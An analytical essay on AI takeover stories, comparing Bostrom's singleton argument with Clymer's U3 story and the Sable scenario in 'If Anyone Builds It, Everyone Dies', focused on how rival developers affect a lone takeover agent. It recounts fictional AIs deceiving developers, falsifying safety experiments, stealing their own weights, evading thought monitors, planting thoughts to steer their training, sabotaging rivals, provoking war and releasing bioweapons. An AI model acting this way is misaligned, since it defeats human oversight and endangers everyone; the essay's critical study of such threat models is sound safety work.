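# AI takeover stories with one decisive system and many competing developers

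## The single takeover agent and the many companies building AI

An AI takeover story is a narrative, offered as a possibility rather than a forecast, in which an AI system takes control of the world from humans. People who worry about advanced AI write such stories because the abstract argument leaves unclear how a computer program would get from a data centre to the control of factories, armies and governments. A story has to fill in the steps, so readers can object to any one of them. Several of the best-known examples appeared in 2025, including Joshua Clymer's story about a system called U3, the Sable scenario in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and AI 2027. They are set in a world of competing AI developers, but in each of them one system, or one formed by a merger, ends up deciding what happens to everybody.

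Writers on AI imagined a takeover by a single machine with no equal long before AI companies were racing each other. Readers may therefore suspect that the stories of 2025 kept the old plot and changed only the setting.

### The older picture

In the most familiar version, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003), a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine would resist any attempt to change its goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It has no malice toward people, but they lose because they might interfere and because it can use the matter they are made of. Other machines play no part in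 the example. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled, able to kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. He also thought that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If it does take days, a competitor one month behind would still be short of human-level AI when the first machine became superintelligent.

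Bostrom developed this into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which relies on two terms. A project or an AI has a decisive strategic advantage when its superiority, in technology and in other respects, is great enough to give it "complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. The same essay points out that people who want the United States to win an AI race rarely use the term, though they have much the same thing in mind; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority". The second term is singleton, which Bostrom (2005) had defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", one that can ward off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic would count, and so would a self-enforcing moral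 code that everyone follows. Two AI systems could therefore create a singleton by striking a bargain, without either defeating the other.

The book also describes a takeover scenario in which researchers build an AI that can improve itself. It becomes better at AI design than its programmers and improves very fast. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be docile while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers, and strikes when it no longer needs secrecy. In Bostrom's scenario, the machine has no peers yet. He mentions other machines in the final phase, when the strike eliminates humanity and any automatic systems that could intelligently oppose the AI.

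### Why rivals hardly appear in it

Bostrom asks in one chapter of the book whether a front-runner would pull away from the other projects, and in another he describes a world of several competing superintelligences. On his account, whether the rivals matter depends largely on the speed of an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems that are better than people at AI research produce stronger AI systems, which are better still at the research, and the cycle speeds up.

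Bostrom illustrates this with a small model. In it, human effort alone doubles a system's capability every 18 months. At what he calls the crossover, the system contributes as much to its own improvement as all the people working on it. If improvement keeps getting easier in proportion to capability, as the steady doubling implies, growth speeds up from there. Before the crossover, dI/dt = cI, where I is capability and c is the constant human effort; afterward, dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18. When the leader reaches that thousandfold increase, a rival on the same curve but six months behind would not quite have quadrupled its capability since its own crossover. Physical limits would slow any real system before it could follow the curve all the way up.

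He illustrates the same point with a race that looks close. One project starts the climb from human level to strong superintelligence six months before the next, and the climb takes a year, so the two climbs overlap. If the first nine months go to reaching the crossover and the last three to everything after it, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of the US-China rivalry, makes a newer version of the argument, that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group has automated AI research. But it adds that the outcome depends on the gap in capability, so a country could not win just by crossing some finishing line a week early. If Chinese systems always remain nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its power.

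The older picture's reason for leaving rivals out depends on a fast takeoff. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting years or decades would probably involve several projects at once. Followers can also copy a leader's ideas, although a leader far enough ahead might stop the leaks or sabotage the competition. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the uncontrolled intelligence explosion probably the most controversial premise among people who take superintelligence seriously, herself included. She writes that many of them doubt that a single AI would rapidly gain the ability to defeat all of humanity. Even the proponents of AI 2027, whose view she considers relatively extreme, expect several competing AIs that grow more capable over years.

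### Weights, copies and hidden goals

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. This affects takeover stories in three ways. A rival that steals the file has the whole model and can close a gap of many months in an afternoon. A system that sends its own weights to an outside computer can keep running there, out of its developer's reach. One model can also run as thousands of copies at once. Bostrom noted in 2003 that, apart from the hardware, another copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing.

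Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights until it behaves as they want on the tasks they give it, rather than by writing its goals in by hand. A model is misaligned if its goals nevertheless differ from those its developer intended, and the difference may not show in its behavior. A misaligned AI that understands its situation has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage from Bostrom's book on a university website, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong, a change he calls the treacherous turn. An AI that does not yet have a decisive strategic advantage may therefore wait for one.

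A misaligned AI with no competitors loses little by waiting to attempt a takeover. If a competitor is some months behind, each month of waiting brings closer a second system that may have different goals. Bostrom considers an AI that accepts its own shutdown because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals, but it would have no such assurance about a system built by another company. Competition could therefore push a misaligned AI to act before it is sure to win, or to look for an ally.

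### Three conditions for a lone agent

Without the paperclips, the older picture comes down to three conditions, which together define the lone-agent picture:

1. There is one system, with one set of goals.
2. No other AI can resist it, bargain with it or change its plans.
3. Its own abilities settle the outcome.

The paperclip maximizer meets all of them. A story with more people and companies may meet some and fail others, so it helps to be clear about what counts as failure.

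Ten thousand copies of a model count as one system here as long as they pursue the same goals. Bostrom argued that an AI could have an advantage in this respect over any human conspiracy. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so each conspirator has reason to worry about being shut out next. A single unified agent does not have that problem. The copies stop being one system if their goals diverge. A takeover also involves more than one system if it depends on collusion, meaning cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people who run them, where the systems have separate goals and work together only because it is useful.

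Rival developers most directly threaten the condition about other AIs, which is that the danger comes from one superintelligent AI that other systems can neither monitor nor counter. Collier identifies this as a specific belief behind the book she reviews, and she thinks its authors largely pass over it. A rival can make the condition fail without winning, by making the leading system do something it otherwise would not have done, such as hurry, hide, or give up part of what it wanted in exchange for peace.

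A story can fail the condition about abilities even if it contains only one AI. For example, the system might win because a company ignores an alarm, or because two governments go to war at a convenient moment. If an equally able system would have lost in slightly different circumstances, the system's abilities alone did not decide the outcome. This is a matter of degree, and authors can often fairly reply that a capable system would have found another way if the first had failed. That reply is more convincing when the story shows some of the other ways.

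### The field at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have public models near the front, and the lead changes as new ones come out. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic describes the model as its most capable for technical work. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from China and are some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so a ranking of public models does not show which company is ahead. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic strictly limited the distribution of Claude Mythos Preview from early April 2026, then launched an updated model together with a version for general use that has additional safeguards.

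This setting makes a takeover story less plausible in one respect and more plausible in another. A system that breaks away from its developer faces other systems only months less capable, some running on computers that no single company controls. But a front-runner's real lead may be larger than outsiders can see, and the strongest system in the world may be one that only a few hundred people have ever used. Throughout this report, "lead" means the time a rival needs to reach the front-runner's current ability, and a "rival" can be another AI system of the same period or the company or state that runs it.

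### What an author can do with the rivals

A takeover story that leaves out competing developers may still show how one escaped system could defeat an unprepared humanity, but readers learn nothing from it about a race to build AI.

A story can also include rivals that have no effect on events. Competitors release their models, officials worry about China, and the leading system acts as it would have done alone. A reader can check for this by removing every rival and asking whether the ending still follows by the same steps. Competitive pressure also counts as an effect. If fear of a competitor makes a company skip a safety test, the competitor has changed events even if its AI never does anything.

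Rivals can also change the course of the takeover. Another company's system might detect the leading system and expose it, fight it, force it to act too soon, or demand a share of the future in exchange for staying quiet.

For any story that includes rivals, readers can ask whether it still ends with a lone agent and, if so, whether the author has given a reason. A reason is a step in the plot that stops the rivals from competing and that readers can test against argument and evidence, such as an intelligence explosion that makes a gap of months impossible to close, sabotage of a competitor's training run, or a merger. An author who shows how the rivals lost, or why they joined in, has made an argument for the lone agent, good or bad, while one who never lets them act has assumed it.

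## U3: a system with rivals four months behind

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, posted in February 2025, gives the leading AI three named competitors and states early on how many months behind each one is. Clymer warns at the start that the story is not a prediction. He did not expect AI progress to be as fast as he describes, or AI systems to be so hard to control. He calls it his "worst nightmare", one of the most devastating futures he finds plausible.

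Clymer was 22 and worked at Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organization, though he wrote the story in a personal capacity. In an interview on *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the story, he put the chance of an AI takeover at maybe 40%. He gave about a 30% chance that AI able to broadly compete with people would arrive within a year. If both happened, he said, events would go roughly as he had written them. He wrote the story because he thinks people don't really believe in such an event until they can picture it. He set the takeover in 2026, which is nearly over, but readers can still test the order of events and his reasons for them.

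### Why OpenEye does not slow down

The leading company in the story is OpenEye, which, like its competitors, is a thinly disguised version of a real one. During 2025 it trains a model called U3, mostly by giving it programming and mathematics problems and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to right answers. By October U3 writes almost all of OpenEye's code. By the winter it runs most of its experiments without being asked, and the staff skim perhaps 1% of the results. The public meanwhile gets U2.5, a weaker model that is still good enough for the chief executive to announce that the company has achieved artificial general intelligence. Outsiders who judge OpenEye by its products therefore underestimate its lead.

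Engineers catch U3 cheating to get higher scores and train the cheating away, but some suspect that they have only hidden the problem. They cannot check, because U3 now reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read. Over a great deal of this private reasoning, U3 reinterprets its original values until little is left of them.

At this point Clymer introduces the competitors: Deepsqueek, a Chinese company seven months behind, and Æ A-Xii and Arthropodic, two American companies four months behind. OpenEye's worried employees have little time to examine U3 or convince anyone else, and the company's plan is "all gas, no brake". The gaps are realistic. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

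Shortly before the story appeared, Clymer (2025), in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, described the same pressure from the point of view of a responsible developer, an imaginary company called Magma. He advises Magma to advance at close to full speed until AI makes its software research about three times faster. He thinks slowing down at some point after that is probably wise, but a company that slows down alone while the others carry on will eventually be "decisively overtaken", which he calls self-destruction. In his view, the choice depends most on whether Magma is among the leaders or lagging, because a company among the leaders may have a lot to gain by staying in the race. In the story, OpenEye is in front and its research is going far more than three times faster, but it does not slow down, so pressure from competitors has changed the course of events before any of their AI systems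 has done anything.

Clymer measures U3's ability by how much faster than human experts it does difficult research. At first it is like a top researcher working at 10 times normal speed, and OpenEye has the equivalent of a thousand copies of its best employee working day and night. Within a few weeks U3 finds improvements that raise its speed to 20 times an expert's, and a few weeks later it reaches 100 times. A competitor four months behind on the same path would not yet have reached 10 times when U3 reached 100. For a while, the story has the kind of intelligence explosion that Bostrom described.

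### U3 turns on its makers and lets thieves copy it

In March 2026 U3 secretly takes control of OpenEye's data centers. From then on it decides what the staff see, including the results of the experiments that test whether they can trust it. It makes good methods for reading an AI's thoughts appear to fail and bad ones appear to work.

U3 could still be found out. It estimates that if OpenEye learned how far the intrusion went, cleaning it up with human labor would take nearly six months. It expects the company to refuse such a long delay because its competitors are so close, so OpenEye might keep running U3 even after discovering the intrusion. By the story's own figures, a six-month stop would turn OpenEye's four-month lead over the American companies into a two-month deficit and leave it one month ahead of Deepsqueek. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Clymer called a six-month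 slowdown "insane" from a company's point of view and asked whether anybody would do it. He said U3 has leverage over OpenEye, although the company does not know it yet.

U3 also prepares a story that blames an outside attacker, because it would have trouble expanding further if OpenEye believed that U3 had betrayed the company.

Foreign governments want the model too. Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, has already stolen earlier versions, including U2.5. It could not steal U3, because OpenEye had given U3 a large part in guarding itself and U3 did it well. Now U3 stops guarding itself and gets a compressed copy to a Mossad informant inside the company. Within months U3 is running in data centers in Israel, China and Russia. From a Russian server it reaches the open internet, where it earns money and gradually acquires computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

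Stealing a model's weights would normally help a follower catch up, which would add a competitor. In Clymer's story, each of these governments now has the most capable model in the world, but the model has its own goals and coordinates with the copies in OpenEye's data centers. The theft therefore spreads a single system across several countries, and on the story's assumptions all four powers with advanced AI are running U3. This step supports the lone-agent picture more than any other in the plot.

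One of those assumptions, which Clymer does not defend, is that the copies keep the same goals while they work for different owners in different countries. His explanation of how U3 became misaligned gives a reason to doubt this. U3's goals changed because it did so much unsupervised thinking. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he argued more generally that if each step carries a small chance of a lasting shift in an AI's goals, enough steps make a shift likely. The copies in Moscow and Beijing also take a very large number of steps. Inside OpenEye, engineers carry U3's memories over from one version to the next, which helps to preserve its ambitions, but no such arrangement connects the copies abroad. They might stay loyal because U3 by now understands its own goals well enough to protect them. If they did not, U3 would have created new competitors with its own abilities.

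### Claudius makes a correct accusation

Some of the other AI systems in the story are misaligned but have different goals from U3's, while others do what their developers intend. These aligned systems start to warn people that OpenEye's lie detectors, which are meant to show whether U3 is being honest, do not work. Arthropodic's model, Claudius, also accuses U3 of hiding that it is misaligned.

Claudius, a competitor's AI, is right about U3, but officials dismiss its warning. They reason that companies behind OpenEye have "every incentive" to call it reckless and slow it down, and they do not want to lose to China over what they see as a debatable scientific concern. Their doubt is partly excusable, because U3 falsifies OpenEye's own experiments to make itself look loyal. Clymer does not say what evidence Claudius has, so readers cannot tell how strong a case the officials are rejecting.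 A later section discusses how far real governments would believe such a warning. In the story, the race discourages caution and also discredits the warning, because one of the few observers able to judge U3 belongs to a company with money at stake.

The warnings fail, but U3 still treats the other systems as a danger and tries to eliminate them. It breaks into data centers and replaces Claudius and some others with imitations that share its goals. The developers keep using the imitations, believing they are their own models. Other rivals defend their data centers too well, and U3 decides that attacking them is not worth the risk.

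At this stage, some systems can keep U3 out, and at least a few may still suspect what it is. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Clymer said that he expects a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems because so many groups are building AI. He said the aligned ones could sabotage a dangerous project or swap its model for a safe one. They could also spy on suspicious biology companies that a misaligned AI might be running, and raise the alarm. In the story, U3 is the one that swaps models. The story shows no aligned system doing any of these things, although U3 spends several months running the kind of company that Clymer suggests they should watch.

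Clymer also said in the interview that replacing the model in another data center is obviously something only a nation state can do, which may explain this. An aligned AI presumably does not break into computers unless somebody with authority tells it to, and the people with authority in the story have decided not to believe it. U3 does not need permission, so if that is the reason, the aligned systems are at a disadvantage even when they are as capable as U3, and would be for as long as governments trusted OpenEye. It is a decent argument, though readers have to put it together from the story and the interview. It does not cover the systems that have other goals and obey nobody. They have as much reason as U3 to break the rules, and the plot does not explain why they do nothing.

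Of the three competitors Clymer names, only Arthropodic has a part in later events. Deepsqueek and Æ A-Xii do not appear again after he gives the length of the lead.

### The strike that the rivals force

With OpenEye deceived and governments eager for its products, U3 could gain power more easily by waiting for heads of state to put it in charge of their armed forces and for companies to build the economy around it. In Clymer's story, it does not wait because human institutions take too long to make decisions and its rivals become "more capable and numerous" every day. It is racing to act before they do, and it settles on a plan that is more violent than it would have liked, but also the surest.

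He described two kinds of time pressure in the interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Each day raises the chance that OpenEye will discover the misalignment and replace U3, and the chance that new competitors will emerge. He mentioned systems in training at DeepSeek, the Chinese company, that would be competitive "in just a few months". The AI has to take control while it still has its large advantage. Only the second pressure depends on there being other AI companies, and it is the one the story emphasizes when U3 chooses its plan.

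U3's weakness is its lack of physical power, since people have the soldiers, aircraft and factories. It therefore develops biological weapons through front companies whose employees believe they are working on medicine. The weapons are meant to remove people's advantage by bringing down modern society. Afterward, U3 would rebuild industry faster than its competitors could.

The surviving militaries might still destroy U3 while it rebuilds. U3 expects to win such a fight but wants to improve its chances first, so it exploits the rivalry between the United States and China. It plants false evidence in Washington that China is about to invade Taiwan, and false evidence in Beijing that the United States is planning to attack Chinese AI supply chains. Each government finds the evidence believable because it fits what that government already suspects. In July 2026, U3 sends a fake order to an American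 ship near Taiwan, and the ship fires on a Chinese base. The president does not know whether the strike was a blunder or an opportunity, but decides to continue the war.

Within two weeks both countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles, and their navies and air bases are badly damaged. U3 had hoped for a full nuclear war, but this does not happen because national security officials find the origins of the conflict suspicious. Clymer remarks that even a superintelligence cannot dictate the course of history. The war also destroys data centers in China, which would presumably set back any independent Chinese AI and any copies of U3 running there, but he does not discuss this.

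Then U3 releases its weapons. The United States and China quickly make an emergency treaty, but they have already used up much of what they could have turned against U3. When a fifth of the world's population is dead, U3 reveals itself to the surviving governments and offers them vaccines and resistant crops if they surrender. Russia accepts. The United States and China refuse, and they fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and conventional ones at U3's bases. U3 survives by deception and by manufacturing more weapons every month, while its opponents cannot replace what they lose. By January 2027, only 3% of humanity is alive. U3 later houses the survivors under glass domes, because it still has what Clymer calls "a grain of morality".

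After the attack, no other AI takes part in the story, not even the systems that kept U3 out of their data centers in the spring. They may have failed because those data centers depend on power stations, engineers and spare parts from the society that has just collapsed, whereas U3 has stocked hidden bases on every major continent. But Clymer never describes their defeat, even though they were the only opponents that could think at anywhere near U3's speed.

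Without competitors, most of these steps would have no cause. OpenEye could stop for six months. There would be no rival states to steal U3 or to fight each other, and U3 could wait for governments to give it control of their armies. A misaligned U3 might well take over in that world too, but it would do so later and by a different route, which would be slower and probably less bloody.

### How long the lead would have lasted

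U3's progress stalls at around 1,000 times the speed of human experts, when improvements to the software become hard to find. Clymer writes that as more nations approach this plateau, computing power will determine the size of each one's "AI population".

While the leader's ability is multiplying every few weeks, followers fall further behind in ability even if they stay the same number of months behind. Once the leader plateaus, every month of progress brings them closer. Clymer does not date the plateau exactly, but he mentions it between events of April and August 2026. If they followed the same path as U3, the American competitors would reach the plateau four months later, between about August and December 2026, and the Chinese one between about November 2026 and March 2027. They might still have fewer chips than U3 and so run fewer copies, but they would no longer think more slowly,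 and some of them already knew how to keep U3 out.

The United States and China have also agreed not to deploy AI much more capable than Nova, OpenEye's new public assistant, except for military purposes and some small-scale research. Companies can still train stronger systems, so the agreement does not delay OpenEye's rivals. It does block part of the slow route to power, because U3 cannot openly use its full ability to run the economy.

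U3's advantage in the spring of 2026 is therefore temporary. It needs to turn its software lead into an advantage that competitors cannot undo by catching up, and the attack does that. By the time its competitors would have reached the plateau, no companies are left to run their models.

The story's dates conflict, so it is unclear whether U3 attacks within its four-month lead. Clymer puts the start of the war in July 2026 and the attack in June 2026, but he also says the attack came two weeks after the war began. June is probably the mistake. U3 starts developing the weapons soon after its turn in March, takes about four months, and uses them four weeks after finishing, which would put the attack around August. Two other details also suggest a later attack. Clymer describes humanoid robots in August as a rare and surreal sight that 15% of Californians have seen, as if nothing terrible had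 happened yet, and at the end the survivors go over every day before September 2026 looking for something that might have saved them.

The table compares these readings with the leads. It assumes that the competitors stay four and seven months behind and follow the same path as U3, with no help from theft and no harm from sabotage.

| Date of the attack | Basis in the story | Time since U3's turn | U3's past level that American rivals have reached | U3's past level that the Chinese rival has reached |
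|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | The date given for the attack | 3 months | February 2026 | November 2025 |
| Mid-July to mid-August 2026 | Two weeks after a war that starts in July | 4 to 5 months | Mid-March to mid-April 2026 | Mid-December 2025 to mid-January 2026 |
| September 2026 | The survivors' memories | 6 months | May 2026 | February 2026 |

If the attack comes in June, every competitor is still weaker than U3 was when it took over OpenEye's data centers. On the later dates, which fit the rest of the plot better, the American competitors have reached or passed that point. They can think roughly 100 times faster than human experts, which was enough for U3 to overpower its own developer. U3 may be ten times faster still, but the competitors are far from helpless, because U3 has spent four months on weapons work, as long as its original lead over them.

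The preparation takes that long because many of the biology experiments need days to finish. At 100 times human speed, U3 can do about 33 years of expert thinking in four months, but Clymer calls the experimental delays its biggest bottleneck. He has U3 replace many of the experiments with computer simulations. Even so, U3 takes only four months to complete a technology that researchers in 2024 had thought was at least a decade away. If the work took a year, the American competitors would have had eight months at or above the level at which U3 turned on OpenEye, and they would probably have reached the plateau as well. U3 might then have had to negotiate with them or fight them. The story's ending therefore depends on U3 being very fast at physical science, which is a stronger claim than that it is fast at improving software.

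### "Superintelligence of the gaps"

Halfway through the story, just after U3 escapes onto the internet, Clymer interrupts to say he is finding it hard to write. He has to invent a weapons program for a godlike mind, and he hasn't seriously studied biology since high school. He also isn't very motivated to do it, because the ending already seems obvious to him. U3 is equivalent to a country of geniuses thinking at 100 times human speed, and it controls a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware.

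He decided that it was not good enough to say U3 wins because it is so intelligent. He calls that explanation a "superintelligence of the gaps", after the "God of the gaps" that people invoke when an explanation is missing, and compares it to the god who arrives at the end of a Greek play to resolve the plot. So he wrote out the war and the plague, while warning that his guesses were "probably wildly off". To readers who object that the experiments would take too long, or that governments would respond in some obvious way, he points to the difference in ability between U3 and a blogger on a Sunday afternoon.

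The answer is somewhat persuasive on whether people could stop U3. If a 22-year-old can think of one route to victory, a far more capable planner can probably think of several, so it does not matter much whether this one would work. But Collier doubts that one AI would rapidly become able to defeat all of humanity, and that doubt is about whether such a planner would exist.

The answer is much weaker when the question is about other AI systems, because a competitor at 100 times expert speed is also far more capable than an amateur blogger. U3's ability to outthink Clymer is no evidence that it can outthink Claudius a few months later, and some rivals successfully defended their data centers, which suggests that it sometimes could not. Predicting the winner requires knowing how much a lead of a few months matters between two superhuman systems, and intuitions about geniuses and ordinary people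 do not help with that.

In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Clymer said he thought humanity had already lost by the time U3 controlled the data center and had leverage over OpenEye, and that the end was predictable from there. His plot leaves the outcome more open than that in the spring of 2026. Most of U3's response to its rivals comes later, including the break-ins, the choice of a violent plan and the war, and U3 would have had no need to hurry if everything had already been decided. Humanity could have lost before U3 won if the only systems that could still beat U3 were also misaligned. But some of the surviving systems are aligned with their developers, and a victory for one of those could have been a victory for people too.

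### What U3's soldiers tell the survivors

In January 2027, U3's human soldiers drive through empty towns and collect the survivors. The soldiers tell them "We had to do it" and say that if they hadn't, other AI systems with colder and more alien goals would have. Clymer calls this "a partial truth", meant to make the survivors accept their new rulers.

He does not say which part is true. Competitors were certainly catching up, and some had goals of their own. If U3 had waited, one of them might have tried something similar, and it might not have left anyone alive under glass domes. But the soldiers speak as if all the other systems were like that, and several were not. Claudius did what its developers intended and tried to warn people, and U3 replaced it with an imitation. The excuse leaves out that U3 had removed some of the systems that would have behaved better.

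U3's reasoning about its competitors also resembles OpenEye's. The company did not stop to examine U3, on the grounds that a competitor would have gone ahead anyway, and officials ignored Claudius because they believed America had to beat China. U3 may even be sincere, since a system that expects to face several others within months, and can't make an agreement it could trust, has a real reason to strike first. But Clymer never shows U3 looking for such an agreement. It deceives the other systems, replaces them or leaves them alone, and never offers any of them a share of the future.

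## Sable: one company's system escapes after an overnight run

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable in chapters 7 to 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. In the retelling in SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter study guide, the competitors have no names and no stated distance from the leader, unlike those in the U3 story.

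Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost none of the Sable story as a forecast. The techniques that produce Sable, its maker's safety measures and its route to power are all illustrations. They predict only the ending, which is that humanity will have no chance against superintelligent AI if companies and countries keep racing to build it. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, where we can predict that the human will lose even though we can't predict the program's moves.

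### A night of unsupervised thinking

A company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, which differs from earlier models in three ways. It has a long-term memory, so it can keep what it learns. It performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law. And it reasons in vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers, but still talks in English. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's companion to a video version of the story, quotes the book's comparison, in which Sable at full size is more like 200,000 brains that share their memories than 200,000 people talking.

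Galvanic runs Sable on hard mathematics for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Each GPU produces 100 vectors a second, so over the 57,600 seconds of the run they produce a little over a trillion vectors. If a vector holds no more meaning than one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need at least 14,000 years to think that many words.

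Sable works on the mathematics in about 13,000 parallel trains of thought. It uses the rest of its capacity to gather knowledge and improve its own thinking, because its training rewarded both. After an hour its thoughts have changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring tools no longer detect the ones about escaping. The book's example is an alarm trained on thoughts about gods who throw lightning bolts. The alarm might still work if the thinker switches from English to Spanish, but it fails when the thinker starts reasoning about electricity and air pressure.

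Sable has no direct access to the internet, so it uses its own training to get out. It knows that Galvanic will adjust its weights the next day to reinforce whatever thinking led to good answers. While it works on the problems, it keeps repeating certain other thoughts so that the adjustment will strengthen those too in every later copy. It proves a few modest theorems. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers still open when the book came out, but it doesn't because a proof would attract too much attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and train on them. A few days later, Galvanic's corporate customers are running Sable on their own networks.

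### An escape without an intelligence explosion

The copies find the planted thoughts in themselves and begin to work together. They steal Sable's eight-terabyte weights file, and Yudkowsky and Soares give several ways the copies might do it, such as exploiting corporate spies or hiding the data in ordinary file transfers. Sable then gains access to 2,000 GPUs through stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud, blackmail or diverted computing time. This is one percent of the chips it had during the overnight mathematics run. A central copy that nobody monitors runs on these GPUs and directs the others.

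Sable then tries to make itself smarter and finds that it has Galvanic's problem. More training would change its goals, and it does not understand its own mind well enough to redesign it by hand. It will not solve this for three years.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose this slow pace. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could then have skipped from the start of chapter 7 to chapter 9, in which Sable becomes superintelligent. They consider this leap entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so.

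The slower version is harder to reconcile with a world of competing developers, because Sable doesn't go through an intelligence explosion until people have already lost. Its competitors have three years to catch up with a system that is hardly getting smarter, so something else has to stop them.

Galvanic is preparing Sable-mini, a smaller model trained to imitate Sable. To spread, Sable first breaks into the company and replaces the new model's weights with weights of its own choosing. (Copying itself into a smaller model is presumably easier than building a smarter one, which may be why it can do this safely.) Once the public has Sable-mini, Sable has enough capacity to keep a file on every person on Earth and decide how to manipulate them. Over the next two months it befriends lonely people, runs scams, influences lobbyists, supplies criminals with software and takes freelance jobs, using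 generated video to get through the interviews. It moves some advanced robots into a remote barn. It also looks for a way into biology laboratories, for example by bribing researchers or promoting laboratory automation.

### What happens to the other developers

Three months later, Sable's main worry is other companies' AI. Sable corrupts their training runs, creates scandals, sets researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chip manufacturing. It cannot reach some military laboratories, because their networks have no outside connection. It therefore looks for a way to weaken human control everywhere while keeping the power stations and data centers it still needs. It decides on a virus that will let it choose whom to save.

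The rivals bring on the pandemic, much as U3's rivals push it into a war. But in SuperSummary's account, no other company's AI detects Sable, warns anybody about it, fights it or bargains with it. Sable's story has no equivalent of Claudius, U3's accuser.

One other AI has a small part. The virus comes out of an institute in San Francisco, and police arrest a researcher who says his AI suggested making a beneficial virus to cure several diseases. In the logs, his open-source model repeatedly warns him against the plan. Either he ignored the warnings or the logs are false. Sable has falsified logs before, when it broke into Galvanic. The model doesn't affect what happens in either case.

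Sable designs the virus with a version of itself that is smarter about biomedicine but, in the book's word, "lobotomized" so that it follows orders. People who catch the virus have what seems like a mild cold, and about a month later they develop twelve types of cancer. The existing drugs treat only eight of them and are in short supply. Sable-mini can propose a cure for a patient after studying their genome for an hour, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. Within a week, human researchers have made Sable-mini twice as fast. After six months a tenth of the world's population is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, who had been at a conference in San Francisco when the virus began to spread. There are so many jobs to fill that nobody resists automation anymore. A year later the cancers come back, and factories turn out humanoid robots to replace the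 workers who die.

The plague explains Sable's isolation better than the sabotage does. A scandal may delay a company by a few weeks, and a corrupted training run may delay it by several months, but its engineers keep their knowledge. With sabotage alone, Sable would have to keep succeeding, in secret, against every serious developer. The pandemic ends the competition without this, because people willingly hand over GPUs to run Sable-mini in order to live, and those GPUs cannot train competitors' models at the same time.

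One remaining gap concerns the military laboratories, which are the reason for the plan but do not appear again in SuperSummary's account. If "every GPU worldwide" includes theirs, the plan worked on them too. But a government with a secret laboratory and a powerful model would have a strong motive to keep some chips back, and it might use the model to investigate where the virus came from.

The other gap is at the beginning, because Sable does not sabotage its competitors until about five months after it escapes. A company four months behind Galvanic, as two of OpenEye's competitors are in Clymer's story, would have had its own overnight run by then. With the same method and as many chips, it could have done the same 14,000 years of thinking in one night. The plot therefore works only if Galvanic's lead is longer than five months or nobody else discovers parallel scaling in the meantime.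 Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that Sable would have watched its competitors and acted sooner if one of them had come close. Acting sooner would have left it less time to gather money, helpers and access to laboratories.

Three years after the overnight run, Sable understands its own thinking. It can now write a smarter version of itself that wants the same things, and it repeats the process until it is superintelligent. In about a week it develops molecular factories. Any people who are left die, either because waste heat from its multiplying fusion reactors boils the oceans or because its solar collectors destroy the crops or block the sun. It turns the solid planets into computers, factories and probes. Its only equals are hypothetical, very distant aliens who have built superintelligences that share their values. Those aliens survive, but their expansion is blocked by galaxies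 that Sable's successor has already taken.

### Why one careful company would not be enough

Other companies matter more in the story's asides than in its events. After the monitoring tools fail, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether Sable was merely lucky. With better tools, they write, Galvanic might have noticed, stopped the run and looked for a deeper solution, while "another company using even fewer clever tricks would charge ahead." "Clever tricks" is their name for safety measures that worked on earlier models and that they expect to fail on a smarter one.

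Another aside applies the same argument to governments. Galvanic might have alerted officials, followed by an argument in a president's office about whether to have Sable build a smarter AI before other countries did. Those urging caution might have won, only for foreign spies to steal a copy of Sable and "more reckless operators" to run it.

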